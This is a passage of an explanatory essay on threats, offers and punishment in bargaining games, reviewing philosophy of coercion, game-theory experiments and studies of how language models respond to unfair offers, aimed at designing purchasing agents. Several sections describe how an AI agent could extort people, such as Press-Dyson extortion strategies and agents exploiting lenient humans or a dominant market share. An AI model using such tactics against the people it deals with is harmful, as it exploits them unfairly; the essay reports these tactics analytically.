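This test is also too lenient towards some people. Without the whalers, the stranded crew would have lost all their oil, so under the test the whalers were making an offer, whatever price they asked. The philosopher David Zimmerman describes an employer who offers a destitute man on an island barely enough to live on, while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because the man would be better off if the employer weren't keeping him there. An agent that applies the subtraction test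 should therefore count everything the other side has done to worsen the agent's position, including any earlier deception that led the agent to turn down other sellers.

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the standard work on coercion, defines threats relative to a moral baseline. A person threatens someone by proposing to leave them worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. The threat is coercive if the victim also has no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, Alice is threatening Bob, because he has a right to his money. Whether he has a reasonable alternative to paying $1,000 depends on how likely she is to press the button.

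On Wertheimer's account, whether a refusal is a threat depends on what rights the proposer has. If nobody is obliged to accept an offer, neither responder is threatening the proposer. If a proposer who offers half has a right to have the offer accepted, the $9 responder is threatening him and the $5 responder isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thinks several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

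Kiener's *Coercion* describes a wider moral test that covers some lawful acts. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but threatening to report it unless the offender joins a clinical trial is not, because the report has nothing to do with the trial. An agent that offers to withhold an honest bad review in return for a discount seems open to the same objection. Elhauge would probably agree if the agent had no other reason to post the review. In one of his cases, a landlord was happy to accept a new tenant but threatened to refuse unless the old tenant handed over 45% of what he had received for his business, and the court voided the agreement.

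Kiener reports that critics consider moral baselines circular. This creates a practical problem for an agent if a threat means a demand for more than one's due. The agent then has to know what is due before it can recognise a threat, so it can't use the idea of a threat to work out a fair share.

Leaving morality out altogether also causes problems. In 1923 the legal scholar Robert Hale argued that property is coercive because the state helps owners keep others out until they agree to the owners' terms. Matt Zwolinski replies in *Are Markets Coercive?* that, by the same argument, a person who won't donate a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it. If every refusal is coercion, the word doesn't help us decide which refusals to object to. Zwolinski prefers to identify coercion without moral terms and then judge how serious it is, for example by how important the lost options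 were and what alternatives remain. By that measure, refusing to sell a hospital a drug it needs tonight is far more serious than refusing a company's offer on one printer, which hardly matters. But this makes the $9 refusal only somewhat worse than the $5 one, and it doesn't settle where to draw the line.

### The dispute over "any offer below 50%"

These differences explain an argument among readers of the novel in which Yudkowsky used his rule. The people in the novel never give in to threats, but they do turn down unfair offers. One reader asked whether "I will reject any offer below 50%" and "I will ignore all threats" aren't threats too.

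Several readers thought that a refusal was also a threat, at least by the textbook definition. One reader pointed out that accepting a 6:4 split with a probability below 5/6 also hurts both sides, compared with always accepting it, and concluded that Yudkowsky must define threats in a way that excludes fair acts.

Another reader proposed defining a threat as an attempt to get more than well-coordinated, rational players could get on average, by making sure that others always get less. Such players would average $5 each in the ultimatum game, so a threshold of $9 is a threat but a threshold of $5 is not. The reader called the $5 threshold a borderline case, though, because a tiny change in the game could turn it into a threat. If the printer seller's cost is $802 instead of $800, the even price is $901, and a firm that refuses to pay more than $900 is demanding slightly more than half the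 gain. Random refusals avoid this abrupt shift from refusal to threat.

A third view was that an act is not a threat if it makes sense whether or not the other side reacts to it. This test resembles Elhauge's. A responder who cares only about money fails it, because rejecting $4 gains her nothing unless proposers respond by offering more.

Another reader suggested that a responder could change her own preferences long before the game, so that accepting less than $5 really would make her miserable. She would then be reporting a fact about herself. But the same reader noted that someone else could do this with a threshold of $9, and that two such people would fare badly if they met.

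The readers who disagreed about the $5 threshold were mostly using different definitions. Only the proposal about well-coordinated players treats $5 and $9 differently, because it assumes that such players would split the money equally. That is plausible when their positions are the same. But Kohlberg and Neyman, who also have rational players in mind, would give a player with a button $15 out of $10.

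### What an agent can check

The table gives the verdicts for people who care only about money, except where it says otherwise.

| Test | $5 refusal | $9 refusal | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act would hurt both sides | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Armstrong, if the default is no deal | Not extortion | Not extortion | Extortion |
| Armstrong, if the default is the offer as made | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
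| Armstrong, if the default is an even split | Not extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| Target better off known not to respond | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| Elhauge | Contrived | Contrived | Contrived |
| Elhauge, if the person would do it anyway | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Predicted baseline, on Yudkowsky's figures | Mostly not a threat | Threat | Threat |
| Subtraction baseline | Offer | Offer | Threat |
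| Moral baseline, if nobody has to accept an offer | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat |

(In the three rows for Armstrong, the default for the button is always that Alice and Bob keep their money.)

The subtraction baseline is probably the easiest of these for an agent to use. The agent only needs to know whether the seller is proposing to withhold a deal or to do the firm some harm it wouldn't otherwise suffer, which it can often tell from his message. It doesn't need to know his costs or feelings. A seller who won't go below $960 is withholding a deal, while one who says he will publish the firm's confidential orders unless it pays $960 is threatening harm. If the seller already has a contract to supply ink and says he will stop deliveries, the baseline is what the contract requires.

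An agent can apply the same rule to itself by never threatening anything worse than taking its business elsewhere. The rule excludes Alice's button and most of what people call extortion, but it still allows the agent to demand nine tenths of the gain.

Elhauge's test is hard to apply to strangers because it depends on what they would have done in a situation that never arose. A market price makes the test much easier to apply. If similar printers sell for $900, a firm that refuses to pay $960 is giving an honest warning, and its agent can show the seller the listings. An agent can also check whether it would refuse an offer if nobody could ever learn of the refusal. But an agent that refuses $1 as a matter of policy does so to influence future offers, so its refusals are contrived even if its standard is modest. Contrivance alone is therefore a poor reason to give up such a policy.

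The two refusals differ only in the number, so a test based only on their form cannot separate them. A test that allows $5 and forbids $9 must set a limit between the two. That limit can come from custom, from a rule that computes each side's share (such as the ROSE value), or from someone's judgment about what the parties deserve.

The least demanding test of a threshold may be whether a deal would still be possible if the other side used the same one. Two people who each insist on $5 can divide $10, but two who each insist on $9 can't. The agent doesn't have to decide who deserves what, but it has to treat the two sides as equals, which is already a standard of fairness. It also needs to know the seller's costs to work out how much there is to divide.

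## Whether punishing unfair offers pays

Refusing a profitable offer always loses money at first. The printer firm gives up $40 by turning down the $960 offer, and it gains overall only if the refusal lowers the prices it pays later.

The seller might give this firm a better price next time. If he instead lowers his price for everybody, most of the benefit goes to other buyers, so punishment can benefit the group even if the punisher loses money. It can also benefit an extorter, because a firm that wants nine tenths of the gain could turn down a price of $900 in the hope of getting $820.

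### When past acceptances become known

Evolutionary game theory models a population whose members follow fixed rules, without assuming that they reason about the game. Rules that earn higher payoffs spread by imitation or inheritance. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) applied this method to a population in which everyone plays both roles equally often.

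The simplest version of the model allows only two offers, say $4 and $1 out of $10. Hard players offer $1 and accept anything. Fair players offer $4 and refuse $1. Soft players offer $4 but would accept $1. If everybody starts out fair, nobody makes a low offer, so a soft player earns exactly as much as a fair one and soft players can become common by chance. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, offering $1 pays better than offering $4, and hard players spread until no other kind is left. Fair players gain nothing from being willing to refuse because nobody knows that they are.

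If proposers who usually offer $4 sometimes learn that a responder will accept less, and offer her less, soft players earn less than fair ones, which stops the drift. A population of fair players can then sustain itself, though a population of hard players still can too. If responders who accept less receive $1 less on average, fair players take over from hard ones whenever they start as more than 30% of a population containing only fair and hard players.

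Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any threshold. A proposer offered either his usual amount or the lowest amount he knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller, and occasionally offered a little less. When nobody learned of past deals, offers and thresholds fell almost to zero. As more players learned of each accepted offer, both rose towards one half. The same two players never had to meet again, so refusing a low offer benefits the punisher here through what strangers know about her.

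The even split, however, depends on a restriction that excludes players who demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. Nowak and colleagues explain in a note that without this restriction, and with good information, players would end up offering nearly everything. A proposer who knows exactly what a responder will accept is in effect receiving an ultimatum from her.

A responder can therefore benefit from a publicly known $9 threshold as well as a $5 one. The restriction is reasonable for people who propose as often as they respond, but a purchasing agent is always the buyer.

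### Who hears about the refusal

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* (2020) suggests why a reputation for toughness might help some people and hurt others. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty people and threatens them with a button that costs her $500 to press. One refuses and she presses it. If the other nineteen then pay, she is $18,500 ahead. She may even want somebody to refuse, so that the rest believe her. A victim who is known never to pay can't count on being left alone, because Alice would be pressing the button to impress the others.

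Armstrong uses "brinkmanship" to mean threatening to blow up a deal unless the other side improves it. If Alice walks away from a decent partnership to show that she carries out such threats, her other possible partners will offer her fewer and worse deals because, unlike the button's victims, they can avoid the person making the threat. Someone who insists on fair terms is also easier to believe, since the other side gains no useful reputation by wrecking the deal.

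The argument depends on how many extorters and targets there are. Two superpowers have no audience of comparable size, so extortion and brinkmanship are much the same for them. A government that faces many terrorist groups has good reason to refuse them all, because each concession encourages more demands and the groups have no other target to frighten. A purchasing model that deals with thousands of sellers is in a similar position. If there are many extorters and many targets, both sides want to look tough, and Armstrong thinks that several patterns of behaviour could then be stable.

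A commenter applied the argument to Walmart, which seems to have done well decades ago by buying only from suppliers with very low prices. Armstrong replied that this was closer to extortion, since a small supplier may have to sell to the dominant buyer or close. In his example, vetting a supplier costs the buyer $1 and no supplier will go below $10. If a vetted supplier asks $10.50, replacing him would cost at least $11, including vetting, so a buyer who turns him down and publicises it loses at least 50 cents to gain a reputation.

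The commenter objected that refusing costs Walmart nothing if it can find another adequate supplier. Refusing would then be ordinary shopping, but in Armstrong's example the replacement costs more. The commenter's question about what separates the two tactics is stronger, because the buyer does the same thing in both. The difference seems to be whether the suppliers can go elsewhere.

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found a substantial net gain from extortion when one player had more power than the other. A reputation for demanding nine tenths drives away partners who can leave but may work very well on those who can't. If one developer's agents did most of the buying in a market, they could together have as much buying power as Walmart, even though each principal was small.

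### Punishment among partners

Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish* (2008), measured the punisher's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their 104 participants, from colleges around Boston, played anonymously in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the other player 2 or 3 units, depending on the version. Defecting earned a player 1 unit and cost the other 1. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to make the other player lose 4.

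Punishment raised the share of cooperative choices from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. But average earnings did not change significantly, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation. Participants who punished more tended to earn less, and the five top earners in the first version never punished. In one game, a player cooperated once and then punished four times while her partner defected throughout. She finished with −10 units and he with −9.

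The winners usually answered a defection by defecting, which left them better off than punishing did. Punishing a defector cost a player 2 units more than defecting and took 3 more units from the defector. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against spending extra to hurt a bad partner than against declining to be generous to him. The two are harder to separate in the ultimatum game, because a responder can withhold her agreement only by giving up her share.

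The participants also changed partners without learning how a new partner had behaved before, so a punisher's reputation couldn't carry over to the next partner. Dreber and colleagues didn't assign people at random to punish, although they did check that the losers hadn't simply met more defectors.

They conceded that punishment might pay in a longer game, and later that year Simon Gächter and two colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested this. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes the experiment, in which 207 people played a public-goods game in fixed groups of three. Each player got 20 tokens a round and could keep them or put them into a common pot, where each token earned half a token for every member. Each player ended the round with 20 tokens if all three kept everything, and 30 if all three contributed everything. But a player always earned more by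 keeping a token than by contributing it. In some groups, players could also give up one token to take three from another player.

| Length of game | Effect of allowing punishment on contributions per round | Effect on earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | +3.6 tokens | −4.7 tokens |
| 50 rounds | +9.6 tokens | About +3 tokens |

People who knew they had 50 rounds ahead contributed more and punished less from the beginning. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the university's account, explains that the possibility of punishment was later mostly enough to keep people contributing, so they seldom had to pay to punish. Some punished even in the last round, when they could gain nothing from it.

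These figures compare groups that could punish with groups that couldn't, so they don't show that the members who punished did better than those who left it to others.

The long-run gain from punishment may also depend on how accurately people can see what others do. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that harsher punishment raised both contributions and net earnings when players could observe contributions accurately. When players observed them imperfectly, a standard punishment option lowered net earnings even in a long game, and a very severe one left net earnings about the same as with no punishment. A purchasing agent that has to guess the seller's costs is closer to the case of imperfect observation. Engelmann and Nikiforakis add that in recent evolutionary models, punishment is less likely to benefit the group when people have a wide range of ways to punish.

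Some people punish those who have treated them well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a ten-round public-goods game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Each token a player put in the pot earned 0.4 tokens for each of the four group members, and a player could again spend one token to take three from another. In every city, people punished those who had contributed less than they had, and in some cities they also punished those who had contributed as much or more.

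| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions were lowest where people punished generous members most. In five of the sixteen cities, the option to punish had no significant effect on contributions. People probably punished generous members partly out of revenge. Players didn't know who had punished them, but generous contributors were the most likely suspects, and people who had just lost tokens to punishment were more inclined to punish them. Herrmann and colleagues found less punishment of generous members in countries where people strongly disapprove of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is strong.

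So punishment by a bargaining agent works only if the other side accepts the standard being enforced. A seller who agrees that $960 was too much may come down to $900, but one who thinks it was reasonable may see the refusal as an insult and charge the firm more next time.

### Extortion without a spoken threat

A player can also extort a partner through an ordinary-looking pattern of cooperation. In the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012) discovered strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other does (*Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*).

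One of them looks only at the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance that she cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If she plays this way for long enough, the average scores satisfy

her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1).

The 1 is what each player gets if both always defect. The 3 is the extortion factor, so her gain above that payoff is three times his.

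Suppose he always cooperates, and let *c* be the share of rounds in which she does. She cooperates 11/13 of the time after a round in which she cooperated and 7/26 of the time after one in which she defected, so *c* = (11/13)*c* + (7/26)(1 − *c*), which gives *c* = 7/11. He gets 3 points when she cooperates and 0 when she defects, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. She averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 she would get if they both always cooperated.

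If he cooperates at random half the time, he averages 1.52 and she averages 2.56. He has given up about 0.39 points, and she has lost three times as much. With an extortion factor of 3, he can't hurt her at a better rate than that, and he can raise his own score only by raising hers. Press and Dyson simulated a player who keeps making small changes that improve his score, against an opponent with an extortion factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, he ended up giving her the most she could get, 3.94 points to his 1.59.

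A player who realises that his opponent can change her strategy has another option. He can defect and accept a low score in the hope that she will settle for a smaller multiple. Press and Dyson therefore compare him to a responder in the ultimatum game. She is offering him a quarter of what the two gain over constant defection, much like $2.50 out of $10, and he can refuse, lowering both their scores. But they note that his resistance is futile if she has fixed her strategy and won't reconsider it, as is always the case with a program that nobody is going to revise.

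There is still a limit to how much she can extort. As the extortion factor rises, the most he can earn falls towards 1, which he could get by always defecting, so he has less reason to cooperate.

### Giving up money to discipline an extorter

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students play 60 rounds each against a computer. They didn't tell the students that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, in the same proportions as the points above. Some students faced an extortionate strategy, and others faced a generous one, which also rewards cooperation but never earns more in the long run than the person it plays.

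| Computer's strategy | Computer's earnings per round | Student's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 20.8 cents | 16.5 cents |
| Mildly generous | 23.5 cents | 26.0 cents |
| Strongly generous | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents |

The strongly extortionate program used an extortion factor of 3. Against a student who always cooperated, it would have earned about 37 cents a round and the student about 19. But students cooperated only 34% of the time with the extortionate programs, compared with 68% with the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program didn't cooperate at all. When a student cooperated ten percentage points less often against strong extortion, the student earned about 1.1 cents less a round and the program earned 2.9 cents less.

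Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students simply hadn't worked out how to earn the most, because the generous programs were equally complicated and students paired with them learned to cooperate. More than half of the students also said afterwards that they had cared about equality.

The program's strategy was fixed, so the students' resistance lost them money without changing how it played. But resistance made extortion less profitable than generosity, so anyone choosing a program to play against such people would have done better with a generous one. The benefit of resisting goes to whoever plays against that program next. In his review *Extortion a prosocial strategy* (2021), Milinski notes that disciplining the other side can't bring later benefits in a one-shot ultimatum game but may in a repeated game.

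People seem less willing to resist when they know they are playing a machine. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students, varying its length and whether students knew their opponent was a computer. When students knew and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both, and in the last 60 rounds the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When students didn't know, the generous program earned more at both lengths.

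This suggests that human indignation may not be enough to make AI agents treat people fairly. An agent that admits to being a machine and deals with the same people hundreds of times has both advantages the extorter needed in Wang's experiment. People might resist more if they thought a company could revise the agent's strategy, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

Whether an extorter backs down also depends on how it is paid. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski gave human players a bonus for finishing ahead of their partner. Extorters then refused to back down, and their partners mostly gave way. The partners' occasional opposition still cut the extorters' gains enough that extortion paid only because of the bonus. Without the bonus, players used a generous strategy. A firm that rewards its agent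 for beating the other side, instead of for the money it saves, could create the same problem.

### Populations of people and AI agents

Agents that refuse low offers may change how people treat each other if people imitate whoever does well. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who keep their roles and copy successful members of their own group. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and responders either insist on 50% or accept 10%. The researchers then add AI agents that never change their behaviour.

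Strict AI responders spread fairness much better than generous AI proposers. A strict responder makes low offers less profitable, so human proposers raise their offers. Once everyone offers half, a human responder loses nothing by insisting on half, and some copy the AI responders. A generous proposer pays strict and lenient responders the same amount, so responders have no reason to become strict. When people nearly always copy whoever earns more, it takes about 58 strict AI responders in the model to make both human groups fair, while generous AI proposers achieve nothing by themselves.

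About eight agents of a third kind were enough, far fewer than the two simpler kinds required. These agents offer half to responders who would refuse anything less, and 10% to everyone else. This makes strictness profitable, as public records of past deals did in the work of Nowak and colleagues. But it works by exploiting lenient people, and Song and colleagues assumed that the agents know exactly the lowest offer each person will accept. These agents also produced full fairness in only about half of the settings tested, against 88% for the two simpler kinds.

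Each time a strict agent turns down an offer of 10%, its principal loses that money, and the model leaves out this loss. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the costs of such agents could outweigh the benefits to society. They tested fair offers only between 40% and 60%, so their results don't show whether strict agents could spread a greedier standard.

A rough calculation suggests that responders who demand $9 out of $10 could also get their way, but they would have to be much more common than responders who demand $5. A proposer choosing between offering $1 and $5 does better with $5 once more than 44% of responders refuse $1. If the strict responders demand $9 instead, he keeps only $1 by satisfying them, so he should keep offering $1 until they make up 89% of the people he meets. A few greedy agents would mostly hurt their own principals, but a developer with nearly the whole market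 could avoid this because its agents would be common enough.

Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, model agents that accept better offers more often and try to offer each person the least that person will accept. People again imitate successful strategies. The population can become fair, stay selfish, or reach a third outcome in which people make decent offers that the agents accept but reject offers from each other. This third outcome disappeared when the agents accepted an even split half the time and were much less likely to accept anything lower.

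How sharply the machines react to a lower offer matters a great deal. Let *γ* be the share of a person's encounters that are with machines, and *f*(*p*) the chance that a machine accepts a share *p*. Raising the offer slightly loses a little money in every successful deal and gains some deals with machines. At a fair equilibrium the two effects balance, which requires

(1 − *p*) × (slope of *f* at *p*) = *f*(*p*) + (1 − *γ*)/*γ*.

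If one encounter in ten is with a machine, the last term is 9. At an offer of 40%, each extra percentage point then has to raise the machine's chance of accepting by at least 15 percentage points. Yudkowsky's limit for random refusals rises by only about 1.4 points at that offer. His limit satisfies the equation only when the last term is zero, that is, when every encounter is with a machine that uses it. Random refusal may save an agent money in its own bargains, but a small minority of such agents would do little to make other people fairer.

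### When a refusal earns back its cost

The printer firm can do a similar calculation for itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that refusing $960 will bring the seller's later prices down to $900. Refusing costs the firm $40 now and saves it an average of $6 on each later purchase, so it pays if the firm expects to buy at least seven more printers. If the firm is buying only one printer, refusing can't save it money.

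A refusal is more likely to work when it is visible, and other sellers who hear about it may also charge less. The agent can help by saying why it refused, so that the seller doesn't blame the lost sale on chance.

Refusing also costs less when the firm has a good alternative. If another shop sold the printer for $970, turning down $960 would cost only $10, and two later purchases at $900 would be enough.

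A greedy refusal costs more than a fair one, but repetition and visibility can make it pay too. If the firm turns down a price of $900 because it wants $820, it loses $100 at first. With the same 10% chance of success, it would save an average of $8 on each later purchase, so thirteen purchases would cover the loss.

The seller's other customers matter more. Suppose he could make a $30 profit by selling the printer to somebody else. He would still accept $900 from the firm, which leaves him $100, but not $820, which leaves him $20. If the firm is his only buyer, he will accept the $820.

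## What language models do with unfair offers

An agent built on a language model has bargaining habits that its principal didn't choose. If the model refuses low offers by default, the principal is already paying to punish people. In the Osaka experiment, GPT-5.4 rejected some unfair offers without instructions to do so. Other models accept almost any offer, and at least one has asked for well over half.

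### The lowest share a model will take

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models released between 2023 and 2025. They varied the sum to be split from $10 to $10,000. They also told each model whether it was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times.

When a model was the responder, they didn't show it offers one at a time. They asked for the lowest share it would accept.

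| Model | Average share offered as proposer | Average lowest share accepted as responder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a smaller 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |

If each model kept to its average, GPT-5 mini would accept $1 out of $10, and Llama 3.3 would only just accept it. Four of the six models would accept $2, five would accept $4, and all six would accept $5.

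Thresholds varied widely around these averages. In Araujo and Uhlig's regression, Llama 3.3's threshold when it played for itself against another AI was about 2% of $10 and about 53% of $10,000. People in the Indian villages, by contrast, became less willing to refuse as the sum grew. When Llama played for or against a person, its threshold was below 8%.

Llama 3.2's minimum acceptable offer was half whenever it advised a person. When it played for itself against a human proposer, with no instruction to be greedy, the regression implies a threshold of about 69% of $10. The model is very small and may have processed the question incorrectly, but it also offered 68% on average as a proposer, so it may simply assign most of the money to responders in either role.

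None of these models had to turn down an actual offer. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.3 70B shares of 100 tokens and found that it began to accept at about 30. That is three times the average it gave when Araujo and Uhlig asked it for a number. A designer who wants to know an agent's threshold should therefore send it offers in the form that sellers will use and count the refusals.

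### Giving away $9 to be safe

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns of behaviour. In "Spock mode", a model proposes to keep as much as it can, and as responder it accepts even very low offers. In "human mode", it favours equal splits and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", which they saw mostly in proposers, it gives away much more than half. A single model can show all three. With $10 to divide, Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% when it played for itself, but advised people facing an AI to offer about 7%.

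The models also had to explain their answers. GPT-5 mini reasoned by backward induction that a rational responder should accept any amount above zero, so it offered 1%. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, suggested keeping $1 and giving away $9, to make a deal likely without leaving the person "completely destitute". Many explanations treated rejection as the main danger and mentioned fairness, if at all, usually as a way to avoid it. Some described the game as zero-sum, or recommended tit-for-tat even though the game had only one round.

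Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its answer. In their January 2026 draft, they suspected that training models to be helpful and polite had made them too generous. Their revised version, *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026), attributes the altruistic offers to the risk that the responder will refuse.

If the models offer $9 to avoid refusal, they greatly overestimate the risk of offering less. Nearly every person accepts $5, and even Mistral's own average threshold for accepting was below half, so the other $4 hardly raises the chance of acceptance. A proposer this averse to refusal would also be easy to extort, since it might give $9 to a responder who had never asked for it.

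GPT-5 mini makes the opposite mistake and often offers too little. If people refuse any offer under 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, so many of its offers would fail that it would earn about 60% less than the maximum possible when playing for itself against a person. These explanations are mostly about the offers models make, so they don't explain much about why a model would refuse one.

### Proposers that overlook the responder

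Refusing low offers can improve later ones only if proposers take refusals into account. To test whether language models do, Polachek and colleagues compared ten models' offers in the ultimatum game with their offers in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. A proposer that takes refusals into account should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

Five models consistently offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from late 2025, so even recent models didn't all offer more when they could be refused.

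DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook prediction for a self-interested player, giving almost nothing in the dictator game and most often offering a single rupee in the ultimatum game. It also made many larger ultimatum offers, and its written reasoning discussed how little it could offer without being refused. A responder known to refuse low offers could probably get more from a proposer like this, but would be less likely to influence one that is most generous when nobody can refuse.

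Polachek and colleagues used the wording and stakes of the Indian experiment and added a top stake of 200,000 rupees. They queried each model 150 times in every condition. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered the share it offered as the stakes rose. Nine of the ten models offered less when they were told they already had 493 rupees, although earlier wealth had made no significant difference to people.

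Seven models made higher offers when given one added sentence telling them to decide as a human would. Most of them already offered more than people do, so the sentence moved them further from human behaviour. The researchers conclude that the models were reacting to the wording and lacked an accurate representation of how people play.

### Punishing on behalf of a stranger

A model whose own demands are low might still punish unfairness to others. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 Chinese adults with GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, in versions released between January 2024 and May 2025. The researchers created 1,017 agents from each model and gave each one the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant.

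In each round, one player divided 30 points with a second player, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points could then give up a set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The second player got nothing back. Each participant or agent made 60 decisions, one for each combination of the six divisions and the ten amounts the observer might have to give up.

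People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishing took more of their points. The models treated fairness as a threshold. They seldom punished a 15/15 split, but punished a 16/14 split far more, and about as much as a 20/10 split. The odds of punishing were about 12 times a person's for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. When punishing takes the most points, someone who punishes a 16/14 split gives up nine of her ten points because a stranger took one more than half.

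Liu and colleagues estimated how much each factor mattered by training a program to predict the decisions and measuring how much it relied on each piece of information. The price of punishing accounted for 31% of that reliance for people's decisions and between 11% and 28% for the models' decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo even punished more often when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, gave the price more weight than DeepSeek-V3 did, which suggests that later reasoning models may weigh it better still.

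The researchers also asked for ratings of emotion, from −100 to 100, after each division and again after each decision. Asking for these ratings led both people and models to punish more. The increase was about the same in o3-mini as in people, and much larger in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use something like emotion. A simpler reading is that a question about feelings makes an angry answer more likely, and an angry answer makes punishment more likely. In either case, a firm that doesn't want its purchasing agent to pay to punish unfair offers should avoid asking the agent how it feels about a price.

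The points were worth a little money to the human participants and nothing to the models, so a model had no real loss to weigh. The experiment also never included a divider who took less than half, so it couldn't distinguish a model that punishes any unequal split from one that punishes only selfishness. The difference matters in the ultimatum game, because a model that punishes any unequal split might reject an offer of $8 as well as one of $2.

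### Sanctions that don't improve cooperation

The prospect of punishment often leads groups of people to contribute more to a common pot. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated Herrmann and colleagues' ten-round public-goods game using Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Allowing punishment raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens of a possible 20 in the human studies Teo uses for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in all six sizes of Qwen.

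The models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters also punished the wrong players, giving more punishment to those who contributed more. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as people in Boston and Copenhagen do. Revenge doesn't explain why the smaller models punished generous players. Models that lost tokens to punishment in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, and the 1.5 and 14 billion versions already punished high contributors more in the first round, before anyone had been punished.

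Teo then relabelled the sanction as a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment", keeping its price and effect the same. The labels produced no consistent ranking. The largest model contributed 7.98 tokens in the final round under "punishment", 7.50 under "deduction" and 5.49 under "fee". Teo therefore attributes the lower contributions to the cost of the sanctions rather than the harsh wording. A program recorded any reply it couldn't read as no punishment, so the models probably punished more than the figures show. Whom the models punished also changed with the wording, and Teo calls for a replication before anyone relies on that pattern.

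Punishment probably didn't help because these models hardly changed their behaviour as the game went on. People's contributions usually fall over ten rounds without punishment, but the models' stayed level or rose. When Teo told the largest model that it was in the last round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. An agent has no reason to refuse a profitable deal if its opponent won't learn from the refusal. Qwen 2.5 is from 2024, and Teo cites a 2026 benchmark in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the final round, so newer models may respond to punishment.

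### Moods, personalities and steering

A model's threshold is also easy to change. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had models respond to every whole-dollar offer below half of sums from $5 to $15. They induced sadness or disgust either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's internal activity. Both emotions make people reject more unfair offers, and they had the same effect on most of the models, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, though one version of Olmo 3 was an exception.

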